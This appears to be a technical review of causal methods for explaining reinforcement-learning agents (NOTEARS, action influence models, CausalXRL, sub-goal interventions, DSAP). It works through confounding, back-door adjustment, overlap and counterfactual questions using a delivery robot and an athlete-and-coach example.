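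Ten variables allow more than 10¹⁸ directed acyclic graphs, too many to compare one by one. Milani and colleagues chose NOTEARS, an algorithm that gives every possible arrow a weight and adjusts all the weights at once. It looks for weights that predict each variable from the others with a small squared error, and adds a penalty that is zero only when the arrows form no cycle. At the end, it deletes every arrow whose weight is below a threshold.

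The basic, linear form of this procedure can reverse an arrow when a variable's units change. Suppose X has a variance of 1, and Y equals X plus independent noise with a variance of 1, so Y has a variance of 2. With the arrow from X to Y, the error is 1 for X, which nothing predicts, plus 1 for the noise in Y, for a total of 2. With the arrow reversed, the error is 2 for Y plus 0.5 for the part of X that Y cannot predict, for a total of 2.5. The procedure chooses the arrow with the lower total, which here is the correct one. If Y is recorded in units twice as large, its values halve, and the totals become 1.25 for the correct arrow and 1 for the reversed one, so the procedure chooses the wrong arrow.

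Milani and colleagues impose some rules of their own at the deletion step. Every state feature must influence its own next value, and nothing in the future can influence the present. A dependency that holds at one time step must hold at all of them. Every feature of the current state must have an arrow to the action, and the action must have an arrow to every feature of the next state.

Other algorithms show why some such rules are necessary. Direct LiNGAM drew arrows from the reward to the passenger's position and to the action, although the action causes the reward. VARLiNGAM, a version for time series, made the same mistake about the reward but otherwise found largely the same relations as the chosen graph. A version of NOTEARS for time series gave a satisfactory graph only with a low threshold, which kept weak arrows that could change with a different dataset. A higher threshold removed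 many connections.

The reversed arrow is understandable because a reward of −10 nearly identifies the action. In the usual version of Taxi, the agent receives that reward for a wrong attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger. LiNGAM assumes that effects are linear and infers the direction of such a link from the shape of the noise. The assumption fails in Taxi because penalties depend on combinations of action and position.

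The rules prevent this mistake but introduce others. They add an arrow from the action to the destination, which never changes during a Taxi run. With enough data, the tables will show that the action does not affect the destination, so the probabilities will still be correct, but anyone reading the graph will see an influence that does not exist. The arrows from every state feature to the action are riskier for an explanation, because a trained agent may ignore some features, and a graph that connects them all to the action by rule cannot show which ones the agent uses.

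Milani and colleagues chose their final graph because it was closest to the true one. This works for Taxi, whose rules are public, but it wouldn't work for a task whose true graph is unknown.

### From clusters to forecasts

Each variable in the tables must have a limited number of values. Taxi's variables already do, but a pole's angle can take any value, so Milani and colleagues group the values that occurred in training into clusters. They then fill the tables from the records, starting from a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta prior to variables with more than two values.

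One of the main benefits of one-step tables is that they remain valid when the policy changes, but clustering can undo this. Suppose one cluster of angles contains nearly upright poles, which fall within a few steps 10% of the time, and tilted poles, which fall 50% of the time. If an agent keeps the pole nearly upright in 90% of its visits to the cluster, the table will record a 14% chance of falling. Under a new policy that visits both kinds of state equally often, the chance will be 30%. The physics and the graph's arrows are the same in both cases, but the table changes because it averages over states that the two policies visit in different proportions.

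To explain an action, the program feeds the current state and the action into the network and takes the most probable next state. It does the same for the alternative action in a "why not" question. The explanation centres on a variable that is predicted to change, and adds that variable's causes, its effects and the reward connected to it. This discards the probabilities the network calculated, so a next state with a 51% chance would produce the same sentence as one with a 99% chance.

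The explanation also includes a forecast of what happens later, an idea from *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The forecast comes from two recurrent neural networks rather than the Bayesian network. They predict the later return, state and action, one for the agent's own choice and one for the alternative. To train the second, the agent follows its policy until somebody asks "why not", takes the alternative action, and then goes back to its policy. In Taxi, a network that received Q-values as input did best, though one that used actual returns was nearly as good.

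These training runs are real interventions because action a is imposed on the agent, which then follows π. Counting how many of them end with a delivered passenger would give the goal probability for the alternative action without any graph. A wrong arrow therefore affects only the account of the next step and its causes, while a poorly trained forecasting network affects only the long-range forecast.

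### Testing each arrow separately

Yu and colleagues use the order of events to set the direction of the arrows, which run only from inputs to outputs. The inputs are the current state and the action, and the outputs are the next state and outcomes such as a crash. For each input and output, the program tests whether the input still helps to predict the output once all the other inputs are known, and draws an arrow if it does. In a StarCraft II exercise called Build-Marine, with six state variables and one action variable, this takes 42 tests.

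Holding the other inputs fixed matters because the agent's policy makes the inputs correlated. If the delivery robot tends to fetch the key when its battery is high, battery and action vary together, and a simple correlation for either one would include some of the other's influence.

Yu and colleagues prove that perfect tests would find exactly the right arrows under any policy, given two assumptions. The first is that the next values of the variables are independent of one another once the inputs are known. The second, which statisticians call "faithfulness", is that every real influence shows up in the data. This sense of the word is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful.

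The second assumption fails if the robot always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose the delivery robot always tries to fetch the key when its battery is high and always forces the door when it is low. It gets the key in 90% of the high-battery runs and in none of the others. Once either the battery level or the action is known, the other adds no information about whether the robot gets the key. The program therefore draws no arrow from either one to getting the key, although both influences are real. For a lunar-landing task, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise to a trained policy while they collected 150,000 samples.

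If the first assumption fails, the goal probability can be wrong even when every table is right. Suppose that in one step out of five, a slippery floor stops the robot from reaching the door and drains its battery. The robot has an 80% chance of reaching the door and an 80% chance of keeping enough charge. The two always happen together, so the chance of both is also 80%, but a model that treats them as independent gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

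An action influence model needs a separate set of equations for each action, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as engine throttle settings. Yu and colleagues instead fit one neural network per variable. Given the chosen action, the network assigns a weight to each direct cause, and the explanation keeps only the arrows whose weight exceeds a threshold. In a small environment designed to contain misleading correlations, this method identified 99.3% of the action-specific dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action scored 97.0%, and using the weights alone, with every possible arrow present, scored 90.0%. These scores measure only whether the arrows are correct, so a model with a perfect score could still predict outcomes badly.

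### Six marines and seven supply depots

The program simulates the most likely next steps and keeps every path of arrows that leads from the current state to a reward. In Build-Marine, the agent earns one point for each marine it produces within 15 minutes. In one example, it builds supply depots, raising their number from 7 to 11. The number of barracks then grows from 1 to 6, and after four steps the agent has six marines. The shortened explanation is that building depots eventually causes the number of marines to rise from 0 to 6.

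The arrows in this chain are correct, but the agent already had seven depots. One is enough to allow barracks to be built, and in StarCraft II each depot makes room for eight marines, so the six marines would probably have appeared anyway. Correct arrows show how an action could matter, but to measure how much it mattered here, the explainer has to simulate the same situation without the new depots. Yu and colleagues describe such a comparison for "why not" questions. Repeating it many times with random outcomes would give two goal probabilities, one with the new depots and one without.

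The Build-Marine graph also lacks an arrow from the number of workers to the next amount of money, although workers gather the minerals. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having tried building workers too rarely for the effect to show. In the lunar-landing task, the program found no causes for whether the lander comes to rest. Yu and colleagues first attribute this to too little evidence as well, but then conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. That doesn't follow, because an event could matter a great deal to the policy even if the agent's records contain little evidence about it.

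For Build-Marine, Yu and colleagues trained the policy on games simulated with the causal model itself. They argue that this makes explanations more faithful, because the same model is used to train the policy and to explain it. The model is missing the arrow from workers to income, so workers bring in no money in the simulated games, and an agent trained on these games has little reason to build them. "Workers don't increase income" would then be false about StarCraft II but would correctly help explain why this agent builds so few. However, the model affects the policy only through training, because the policy does not use it when picking an action.

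Agents trained with the sparse causal model learned about as well as agents trained with models in which every variable could influence every other. Yu and colleagues also prove that allowing more arrows never makes a perfectly trained model less accurate, so anyone who wants a short explanation has to accept some loss of accuracy. With limited data, however, extra arrows can reduce accuracy.

### Counting units in MicroRTS

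Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of StarCraft II variables to six by hand. Zhang and colleagues also had to reduce the number of variables in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which two players gather resources, produce units and fight. The board has 16 × 16 squares with 27 features each, or 6,912 numbers. Their program, CausalXRL, replaces these with features that human experts nominate, such as the number of blue workers or red barracks. It learns the arrows between these features from data, but experts still choose which features the graph can include.

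For every ordered pair of features, CausalXRL tests whether the level of one affects the next change in the other. It fits Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and estimate how uncertain the total is. The model predicts the change in, say, red heavy units when the number of blue ranged units is average and again when it is one standard deviation higher, with everything else held constant. If at least 97.5% of the estimated differences have the same sign, CausalXRL draws an arrow. It also holds elapsed time constant to avoid arrows between numbers that merely grow together, as the StarCraft II workers and depots may.

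This estimates an effect only if the features include everything that influences both sides of an arrow, which Zhang and colleagues assume. The unit counts omit the units' positions and each player's resources. In one example, blue heavy units and blue ranged units reduce each other's numbers, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a trade-off in production. Both types cost two resources per unit and come from the same barracks, so the arrows may reflect a shared budget. Adding a heavy unit without spending resources would leave the budget unchanged, and might not change the number of ranged units.

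Zhang and colleagues also checked how requiring more certainty for each arrow changes the graph. Moving from a 90% interval to the default of 95% removed five arrows, including those from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units. Both follow directly from the rules, since only bases produce workers and only barracks produce heavy units. Perhaps the number of bases varied too little in the recorded games for its effect to show. At 99%, both arrows between blue heavy and blue ranged units also disappeared. A strict threshold therefore removed real mechanisms, but a loose one would add false arrows. There are 132 possible arrows among the 12 unit counts, so even a 5% error rate could add six or seven false ones.

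The program draws two kinds of graph from the same fitted models. A global graph shows, without weights, the arrows that hold across all the recorded games. A local graph shows how strong each arrow is at one moment in one game. In the example above, the local graph contains a chain from blue barracks to blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. A few steps later, a blue ranged unit destroyed a red heavy unit. When Zhang and colleagues had blue produce a heavy unit instead, that unit also destroyed a red heavy unit. Both outcomes fit the graph, but each comes from a single game. Restarting the game many times from the same position with each choice would test the strength of the arrows and give a goal probability, which the graph does not provide.

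### How well the MicroRTS graphs predict

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their graphs could predict a trained agent's actions in four games. The graphs in this test included the actions as well as the raw features of each game, and MicroRTS appeared in a reduced form. The percentages of correct predictions were:

| Game | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
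| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the graphs are faithful to the agents' behaviour, but say the graphs don't recover the agents' internal reasoning. Even the claim about behaviour needs care, because the test left out every moment at which the method identified no cause for the action, meaning the local graph had no arrow into it. Each prediction also used features that the global graph does not list as causes of the action. Finally, a sum of many trees is more flexible than one tree, so some of the gain could come from the regression method. A fair test of the arrows would compare the same regression method with and without the graph.

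CausalXRL has a clearer advantage in speed. It built the graph for MicroRTS-Lite in half a second, while two established discovery algorithms took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds. Nobody compared the arrows in these graphs with the true ones, so it is unclear whether CausalXRL's graph is more accurate.

In the user study, eight people with more than seven years' experience of strategy games predicted how a MicroRTS game would continue. They got all eight answers right with local causal graphs but only four without them, although in the second case they could look back at earlier positions and see a score for how much each feature contributed. One question was which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a participant with the graph could look for the answer in its arrows. Each expert answered different questions under the two conditions. If only the four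 who failed without the graph had different results under the two conditions, a split this one-sided would arise by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory.

The experts rated the local graphs between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 for understanding, satisfaction and sufficient detail. The global graphs scored lowest for sufficient detail, at 3.75, and one expert remarked that the strengths were missing. The same expert at first thought the negative arrows in both directions between heavy and ranged units were a contradiction, and understood them as a trade-off only after the experimenter helped.

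### Sub-goals as interventions

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns a graph whose nodes are sub-goals, unlike a graph of unit counts, which contains no particular goal. The method is meant to train agents faster, not to explain them, but its central quantity is a difference between two goal probabilities.

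Khorasani and colleagues begin with the example of a craftsman who needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe and earns a reward only for the pickaxe. The pickaxe is an "AND" sub-goal because it requires all of its direct causes, while an "OR" sub-goal requires just one. The agent first learns to obtain wood and stone. It then obtains one or both on purpose, keeps exploring, and records what else becomes possible. Because a sub-goal in this framework stays achieved once reached, Khorasani and colleagues treat obtaining the stone as the intervention do(stone = 1).

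The expected causal effect of a sub-goal on the final goal is:

P(goal within Δ steps | do(sub-goal = 1)) − P(goal within Δ steps | do(sub-goal = 0))

The full definition also allows holding other sub-goals at 0. Suppose the craftsman has a 60% chance of finding wood in the time that remains and always makes the pickaxe once he has both materials. Stone then has an effect of 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Holding wood at 0, so that he never gets any, reduces the effect of stone to 0. An agent that ranks its sub-goals by this effect spends less time on useless ones. When the sub-goals form a tree, the amount of training needed grows at least with the square of their number if the agent picks them at random, but only with the square of that number's logarithm if it picks them by effect.

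The number has two limitations as an explanation. First, like any goal probability, it depends on the later policy, so an agent that is still exploring will be less likely to reach the goal with a piece of stone than a trained one. Second, obtaining something changes more than one variable. If the delivery robot starts with a high battery and somebody hands it the key, it delivers with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If it has to drive so far for the key that its battery runs low, the probability is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The effect of having the key is the same in both graphs, but a bystander who asks why the robot went to get the key needs the second probability.

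Khorasani and colleagues prove that data can identify only some of a sub-goal's parents, which they call discoverable parents. To find out whether an AND sub-goal requires stone, the agent must observe what happens when it has everything else the sub-goal requires but no stone. Suppose a furnace requires both stone and a stone pickaxe, and the pickaxe also requires stone. The agent can never have the pickaxe without having obtained stone, so it cannot discover the direct arrow from stone to furnace. The missing arrow doesn't affect predictions about ordinary play, but it would matter if someone gave the agent a pickaxe before it had obtained stone and asked whether it could now build a furnace.

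A second theorem shows that a suitable penalty on the number of arrows leads to the correct direct causes under a particular noise model. The experiments instead penalize the size of the weights, which the theorem does not cover. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the learned graphs had on average 6.0 missing and 6.3 extra arrows, compared with 4.2 missing and 15.6 extra for an earlier method. The earlier method might still give better goal probabilities despite making more errors in total, because a missing arrow into an AND sub-goal leaves a requirement out of the model, which then overstates the chance of success.

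### One cause for a whole policy

A causal graph of a robot arm with many joints, over hundreds of time steps, would need thousands of arrows. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a graph with a single arrow, from a summary variable Z to the total reward Y. Most of the effort goes into determining what Z should be.

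Kekić and colleagues add a small random shift to every action a trained agent takes and record how the reward changes. The program then learns two formulas. One combines the states and actions of a run into Z, and the other converts a pattern of shifts into a change in Z. The formulas fit if the small model responds to the shifts as the full system does. Each formula adds up separate contributions from every variable at every time step, so they can display it as a heat map.

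Because the shifts are random, they and the reward cannot share a cause, which makes this the most secure causal evidence among these methods. The arrow is fixed in advance, so only the formulas can be wrong. Kekić and colleagues prove that if a pair of formulas fits perfectly, it is the only one that does, apart from changes of scale and starting point. The proof covers systems in which noise is added to each variable, and it assumes that Z affects the reward. It does not guarantee that a perfect pair exists, and with real agents the fit is approximate.

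The method found faults that nobody had introduced on purpose. One agent had to swing a pendulum upright and received more reward when the pendulum swung clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetric. Another agent let the pendulum tip over near the end of the run, and the heat map correctly indicated that more negative torque would have prevented this. In a simulation of robot table tennis, rewards were high when the robot swung its arm back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when it swung forward too early. The heat map also marked balls near the outer edge of the table as difficult, and an analysis of 400 missed balls supported this.

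Kekić and colleagues explain why a policy performs well or badly overall, not why the agent took a particular action. Small shifts around the agent's usual movements also can't show how it would perform with a completely different stroke. Getting goal probabilities would require replacing the total reward with a variable that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The present model does not suit such a variable because it assumes a linear effect with normally distributed noise.

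### Larger agents, and who names the variables

All of these methods need somebody to choose meaningful variables, or at least to record the agent's states as a manageable list of numbers, before the program can look for arrows. That is harder for agents that work from camera images or text. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) start from labelled concepts and build the arrows into the network. They take a trained policy, keep its inner layers, and train a new output stage that can use those layers only through the concepts. For an aircraft following another, the concepts are the pilots' terms lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive.

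Training then pushes the concepts to behave as an explanation would describe them. Changing an absent concept should leave the output unchanged, the concepts that are present should be enough to produce the expert's action, and their contributions should add up. If "climb" is present, the program can measure how much of the pitch command it caused. This effect is real within the new output stage, but Rountree and colleagues point out that it doesn't describe how the original observations affect the output. If an engineer flies the aircraft with the original policy and uses the new stage only for explanations, the two could issue the same command for different reasons. The explainer would also still need a model of the flight to tell whether climbing will keep the aircraft in formation.

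Some researchers working on language models also start from variables that people have already named. Kekić and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Atticus Geiger and others, who align a language model's network with a causal structure specified beforehand. For an agent that shops online by reading and writing text, someone would have to define variables such as "logged in" or "item in the basket" and find a reliable way to read them off each page. A graph of sub-goals might suit such a task, but the assumption that a sub-goal stays achieved would fail, because a login can expire and a shop can empty a basket.

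## An athlete and a coach: when logged data give the wrong probability

Many of the probabilities in the earlier examples came from an agent's own runs. An agent can also learn from logs of people's decisions, such as recordings of human drivers, and sometimes an engineer has only those logs. They can give the wrong probability in the same way as the clinic's records without the patients' ages.

Schulte and Poupart give an example from sport. An athlete is either healthy or injured, and either close to the goal or far from it. The goalkeeper is also either healthy or injured. Each of these three variables is independent of the others, with a 50% chance of either value. The athlete shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal, and a shot scores only if he is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is injured. The athlete knows whether he is healthy. His coach learns from match records,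 which include positions, shots and goals but not injuries.

### The coach's two answers

The coach looks up all the shots from close to the goal. Healthy players took every one of them, so they scored whenever the goalkeeper was injured:

P(goal | close, shot) = 1/2

Suppose the coach then orders every player who gets close to shoot. Half of these players are injured and cannot score:

P(goal | close, do(shot)) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4

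In a talk, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, Schulte and Poupart tell an invented story about the coach of the Vancouver Canucks, an ice hockey team. He sees that the Edmonton Oilers score with 50% of their close shots, so he tells his own players to shoot whenever they get close. They score 25% of the time, and he wrongly concludes that they are worse players. The rates differ because a player's own decision to shoot is evidence that he is healthy, while a shot on the coach's orders is not.

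The athlete doesn't have this problem. When he is healthy and close to the goal, he scores on half his shots whether he decides to shoot or somebody tells him to.

The displayed formula for scoring in the 2024 paper mistakenly omits the player's health. The sentence that introduces the formula includes it, as do the structural equations later in the paper and the slides for the talk. The probability of 1/4 also depends on health, because if health had no influence on scoring, players who shot on the coach's orders would also score half of the time. Schulte and Poupart treat this as a separate case, in which health affects only the decision to shoot. Both probabilities are then 1/2, and health is not a confounder.

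The coach's mistake carries over to plans with several steps. Suppose he tells players close to the goal to shoot half of the time and otherwise to pass. A shot always ends the attack, and after a pass the team has a 50% chance of keeping the ball close to the goal and choosing again. If p is the chance that a shot scores, the chance V that the attack ends in a goal satisfies:

V = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × 1/2 × V

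This gives V = 2p/3. With p = 1/2 from the match records, the coach expects a goal from a third of these attacks. The correct p is 1/4, so only a sixth will produce one.

### Why the athlete's probabilities agree

The explanation is Schulte and Poupart's rule about conditioning on the direct causes of an action, which also applied to the delivery robot. Formally, if X is a set of variables that includes every direct cause of the action A, then for any outcome Y:

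P(Y | X, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X, A = a)

The proof starts from the product of conditional probability tables. An intervention removes only the action's table, so for any complete set of values in which the action is a, the two joint probabilities differ by a single factor:

P(all values) = P(all values after do(a)) × P(a | direct causes of A)

A conditional probability is one sum of such terms divided by another. If X fixes all the direct causes of the action, the extra factor is the same number in every term and cancels. This happens for the athlete, whose X includes both position and health. The coach's X includes only position, so his sums mix terms for healthy players, where the factor is 1, with terms for injured players, where it is 0. The factor therefore doesn't cancel, and it removes the injured players from his calculation.

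An explainer needs only those observations that the agent's policy responds to. In a driving example from the same paper, the decision to brake depends on whether there is a car in front and whether that car's tail light is on. Conditioning on these two facts is enough, even if the driver's recordings contain many others. The action must also sometimes occur under the given conditions, because otherwise the probability on the right is undefined.

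### Which records meet the condition

Whether the two probabilities agree depends on who made the decisions and what the learner can see:

| Source of the records | Do the probabilities agree? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own exploration | Yes | The learner has all the inputs behind its actions |
| Runs of the policy under evaluation | Yes | Both use the same inputs |
| Go masters' games, for a program learning Go | Yes | The board hides nothing |
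| Drone footage of drivers, without tail lights | Not in general | Drivers brake for lights that the footage omits |
| Match records without injuries | Not in general | Players respond to their health |

The agent may explore with a different policy from the one it is learning, for example by taking a random action now and then, and the probabilities will still agree because both policies use the same inputs. In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, the published version of their argument, Schulte and Poupart (2025) ask whether the learner could carry out the policy that produced the data. The coach could not follow the rule "shoot if close and healthy", because he doesn't know who is healthy.

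An explainer can apply the same test to a robot's logs by checking whether the recorded columns contain everything needed to reproduce the robot's choices. A robot may have used a camera and a memory of earlier events to learn from its own experience, while the logs reduce each situation to five variables. The robot's own estimates are then free of confounding, but the explainer, like the coach, sees only part of what guided the choices. If the athlete remembers that the goalkeeper was limping earlier and shoots more often for that reason, even a coach with complete injury records for his own players will overestimate how likely a shot is to score when he orders it.

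An agent may not always know the causes of its own actions. Schulte and Poupart cite Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk he is. He may not notice this influence, so his inclination towards a risky bet should itself make him reconsider. They reply that a computer program's interface defines its possible inputs, which makes hidden influences on its decisions unlikely. This is a reasonable answer for the program, provided someone has recorded those inputs for the explainer.

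The rule is also easier to apply to the next state than to a distant goal, because the probability of reaching a goal depends on the later policy. The robot in six rooms learned entirely from its own experience, but its success counts mixed early, clumsy runs with later, better ones. Records of Go masters' games could mislead in the same way. If stronger players prefer a certain move, they will win more often after playing it, partly because they also play the rest of the game better. The board shows the whole position but not how well the players will continue.

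### What a known graph adds

Suppose the club starts to record injuries. The coach can now calculate the success rate of shots separately for healthy and injured players. He then weights the two rates by how common each group is among all players close to the goal, not just among those who shoot:

P(goal | close, do(shot)) = Σ over h of P(h | close) × P(goal | close, shot, h)

Here h is the player's health, either healthy or injured, and the formula is the back-door adjustment formula. The graph shows which variables the coach may use for h. They must not be effects of the action, and they must block every path between the action and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. In this example, the path runs from the shot back to the player's health and then to the goal.

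There may be several suitable sets of variables to adjust for. If health influenced the decision to shoot only through a team doctor's clearance, the coach could adjust for the clearance instead of the injury. Without the graph, he would have to guess which columns of the data to adjust for.

Schulte and Poupart wonder how useful the formula is to a learner who cannot see the confounder. They suggest that the athlete, who can see it, might calculate the 1/4 and pass it on. A graph can occasionally help even if nobody recorded the confounder. If the shot influenced the result only through the ball's recorded speed and direction, and health affected these only through the decision to shoot, the front-door formula would give the shot's effect on the result. It would probably fail here, since an injury is likely to make the shot worse.

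### If injured players never shoot

The back-door formula includes the success rate of injured players who shoot. Schulte and Poupart set this rate to 0 and get the correct probability, 1/4, but the 0 comes from the rule for scoring, which the coach does not know. His records contain no shots by injured players, so his estimate would be 0/0, and collecting more seasons of the same records would not change that.

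A program might hide this gap. With the uniform prior from the delivery example, it would enter 0.5 for the missing rate, and the adjusted answer would be:

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

This is the same as the unadjusted answer, although the program has formally corrected for injuries. Without any assumption about injured players, their success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the probability of scoring when the coach orders a shot could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The coach can get this interval without injury records, because half of the players close to the goal shoot, a quarter of all players close to the goal score, and nobody knows how many of those who didn't shoot would have scored.

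The situation improves if players sometimes act out of character. Suppose that, close to the goal, healthy players shoot 90% of the time and injured players 10%. A thousand chances would then give, on average:

| Player | Chances | Shots | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 500 | 450 | 225 |
| Injured | 500 | 50 | 0 |

There were 225 goals from 500 shots, so the observed success rate is 0.45. The effect of ordering a shot is still 0.25, because the order doesn't change anyone's health. This time the coach can calculate it from his records:

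1/2 × 225/450 + 1/2 × 0/50 = 0.25

Statisticians call the presence of each action in each group "overlap". Overlap can exist but be too small to be useful. If healthy players shot 99% of the time and injured players 1%, the same thousand chances would include only five shots by injured players. If all five failed, a uniform prior would put the injured players' estimated success rate at 1/7, and the adjusted answer would rise to 0.32. With 50 failures it would be 0.26.

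Lack of overlap is a particular problem for "why not" questions about trained agents. These questions are about actions the agent didn't take, and an agent that has settled on one action in each state leaves no records of the others. Records from its training may help if it explored widely. Otherwise, somebody has to make the agent take the other action, as Milani and colleagues did when they trained their forecasting networks.

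Experiments can also help when logs are confounded. Bareinboim and colleagues' introduction discusses agents that first learn from existing records, which may be confounded, and then refine what they learned by acting. Schulte and Poupart describe one such method, by Zhang and Bareinboim, which uses the records to calculate an interval for each action's effect, then explores assuming each action is as good as its interval allows. The coach could start from his interval of 25% to 75%, pick 100 close chances at random and order a shot each time. The share that scored would usually be within about nine percentage points of the true rate.

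### Sub-goals that the action affects

Conditioning on health helped, but conditioning on more variables can mislead if one of them is a sub-goal that the action affects. When the delivery robot has a high battery, fetching the key more than doubles the chance of success, but only by making the door more likely to open. If the explainer compares only the runs in which the door opened, both actions lead to a delivery 90% of the time, so the choice seems not to matter.

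Conditioning on the key can even reverse the ranking. A robot that forces the door never has a key, so someone might try to make the comparison fair by looking only at runs without one. Among these runs, forcing succeeds 36% of the time and fetching never does, because a robot that tried to fetch the key and failed cannot open the door.

These figures are consistent with the rule about direct causes. When the battery is high and the door is open, the chance of a delivery is 90% whether the robot chose to fetch the key or somebody made it. The observed and interventional probabilities agree, but they no longer measure the full effect of the action. When Schulte and Poupart extend their rule to questions about what would have happened after a different action, they explicitly exclude effects of the action from the conditioning set.

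Logged data can mislead even more when a cause is hidden. Among runs where the door opened, the delivery robot made its delivery in 79% of those that began with fetching and 75% of those that began with forcing. The difference comes from the battery, which the explainer had no data on and which was more often high when fetching opened the door. Fetching itself doesn't help once the door is open. The action and the battery were unrelated at the start, and became related only because the explainer selected runs where the door opened, which depends on both.

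Choosing the robot's actions at random would not prevent this, because the selection happens after the action. The explainer can still report sub-goal probabilities as stages of a route, but the 79% and 75% on their own do not measure which action is better.

Effects of the action can also mislead a program that learns which features an agent responds to. Schulte and Poupart discuss a problem that de Haan and colleagues called "causal confusion". A car's own brake light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and recordings may give both events the same time stamp. A program trained to imitate the driver could predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, it would brake only if its brake light was already on, and would ignore the car in front. An explainer using the same recordings could give the brake light as the reason for braking. Schulte and Poupart suggest removing effects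 of the action from the program's inputs, or asking how often the driver would brake if somebody else switched the light on.

### When the goal influences the action

A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input, so a single policy can serve many goals. The goal is then a direct cause of the action, and an explainer who pools data from different goals can make the coach's mistake. Suppose a delivery robot takes the lift to upper floors and a ramp to rooms on the ground floor, and deliveries upstairs fail more often because more doors there are locked. If the logs omit the destination, taking the lift will appear to reduce the chance of success.

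*DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of confounding in such agents. In its causal graph, a hidden property, such as an object's shape, influences both the state a robot arm observes and the goal it receives. An arm that has learned to lift a cube may then fail to lift a sphere.

Wang and colleagues can't average over the hidden property without knowing it, so they use a learned causal graph instead. Its arrows run from the action and the current state to the next state. The program uses the graph to filter irrelevant features out of the state, gives the graph to the policy as an extra input, and averages the results over several sampled graphs.

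They tested the method on a simulated robot arm in conditions that differed from training. The arm had to lift a sphere instead of a cube, wipe a table with more friction, and stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes and colours next to an immovable block. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts over ten random seeds:

| Task | DSAP | Best competing method | DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph |
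|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 94.6 | 90.1 | 77.4 |
| Wipe | 96.9 | 81.6 | 75.6 |
| Stack | 89.9 | 86.9 | 81.3 |

The results of DSAP and its closest competitors have standard deviations of 7 to 11 points between seeds, so only the improvement in wiping is clearly larger than chance variation. DSAP did best in two of three further tasks and came second to an earlier method in the third, which was reaching a target (92.8% against 94.8%). Removing the state-filtering step reduced success to between 58% and 72% in the three tasks in the table, so much of the benefit depends on that step.

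Wang and colleagues present the wrong-graph condition as a test of interpretability. The agent performs worse when it trains with a wrong graph, which is some evidence that the graph affects its behaviour. But the condition doesn't test whether the graph helps anyone understand a decision.

Their adjustment is also for a different quantity, the action the agent would take if somebody set the state, rather than the probability that an action achieves the goal. If the policy responds only to the observed state and the goal, conditioning on both gives a causally valid probability, even though the shape is hidden. But that probability is an average over the shapes in the records. An arm that learned with cubes might have a 95% chance of lifting them and a much lower chance of lifting spheres, but the display would show 95% for both. Recording the shape would help only if the records included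 enough spheres.

### What would have happened

People often ask about an action after seeing what the agent did. Suppose the coach sees a player get close to the goal and not shoot, and wonders whether a shot would have scored. Schulte and Poupart call this a what-if question. In the original example, the answer is 0, rather than 1/2 or 1/4, because only an injured player would have held back. The question concerns the players who didn't shoot, while the 1/4 is an average over everyone close to the goal. Half of them shoot, with a success rate of 1/2, and the other half would never score, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4.

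If healthy players shoot 90% of the time and injured players 10%, a tenth of those who hold back are healthy. If the players who held back had shot, they would have scored 5% of the time. A coach who used the observed 45% would think they were wasting good chances, when most of them were injured and had good reason not to shoot. For the athlete, the what-if probability equals the ordinary one, because he already knows his health and his choice adds no information about it.

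The answer to a hindsight question also depends on the outcome. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal passes, which can happen in the 90% version of the example. His team keeps the ball, and he shoots and scores a moment later. Before he scored, the probability that an immediate shot would have gone in was 50%. The goal shows that the goalkeeper is injured, and injuries last in this example, so an immediate shot would certainly have scored.

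The explainer first updates the probabilities of the hidden conditions using everything that happened, including the outcome. He then replaces the equation for the action with the alternative, here "shoot", and finally calculates the new result with the updated probabilities. The athlete's records of how often shots succeed would give only the 50%. Hindsight questions therefore need more than conditional probabilities, even when an agent learns from its own actions and nothing confounds them.

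Even knowing the exact success rate of every action may not be enough to tell whether a different action would have succeeded in a particular case. Suppose a player takes one penalty per match and scores half of the time whether he shoots left or right. The goalkeeper might pick a side at random before each kick and save only shots to that side. Or he might be fit for half of the matches and save everything, and be injured for the rest and save nothing. Both possibilities predict the same success rates, however many penalties the player takes. But if the goalkeeper has just saved a shot to the left, a shot to the right would certainly have scored in the first case and failed in the second. Only the structural equations, which describe how the goalkeeper's chosen side or fitness determines the result, distinguish the two cases.

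Schulte and Poupart observe in their talk that an agent does not know the outcome when it makes a decision, so it is unclear how hindsight questions would help it choose. They mention one use in training, where a program adds imagined transitions to the agent's real experience. Explanation is a more natural use. Bareinboim and colleagues associate hindsight questions with explanation and transparency, and give the example of asking whether braking hard prevented an accident.

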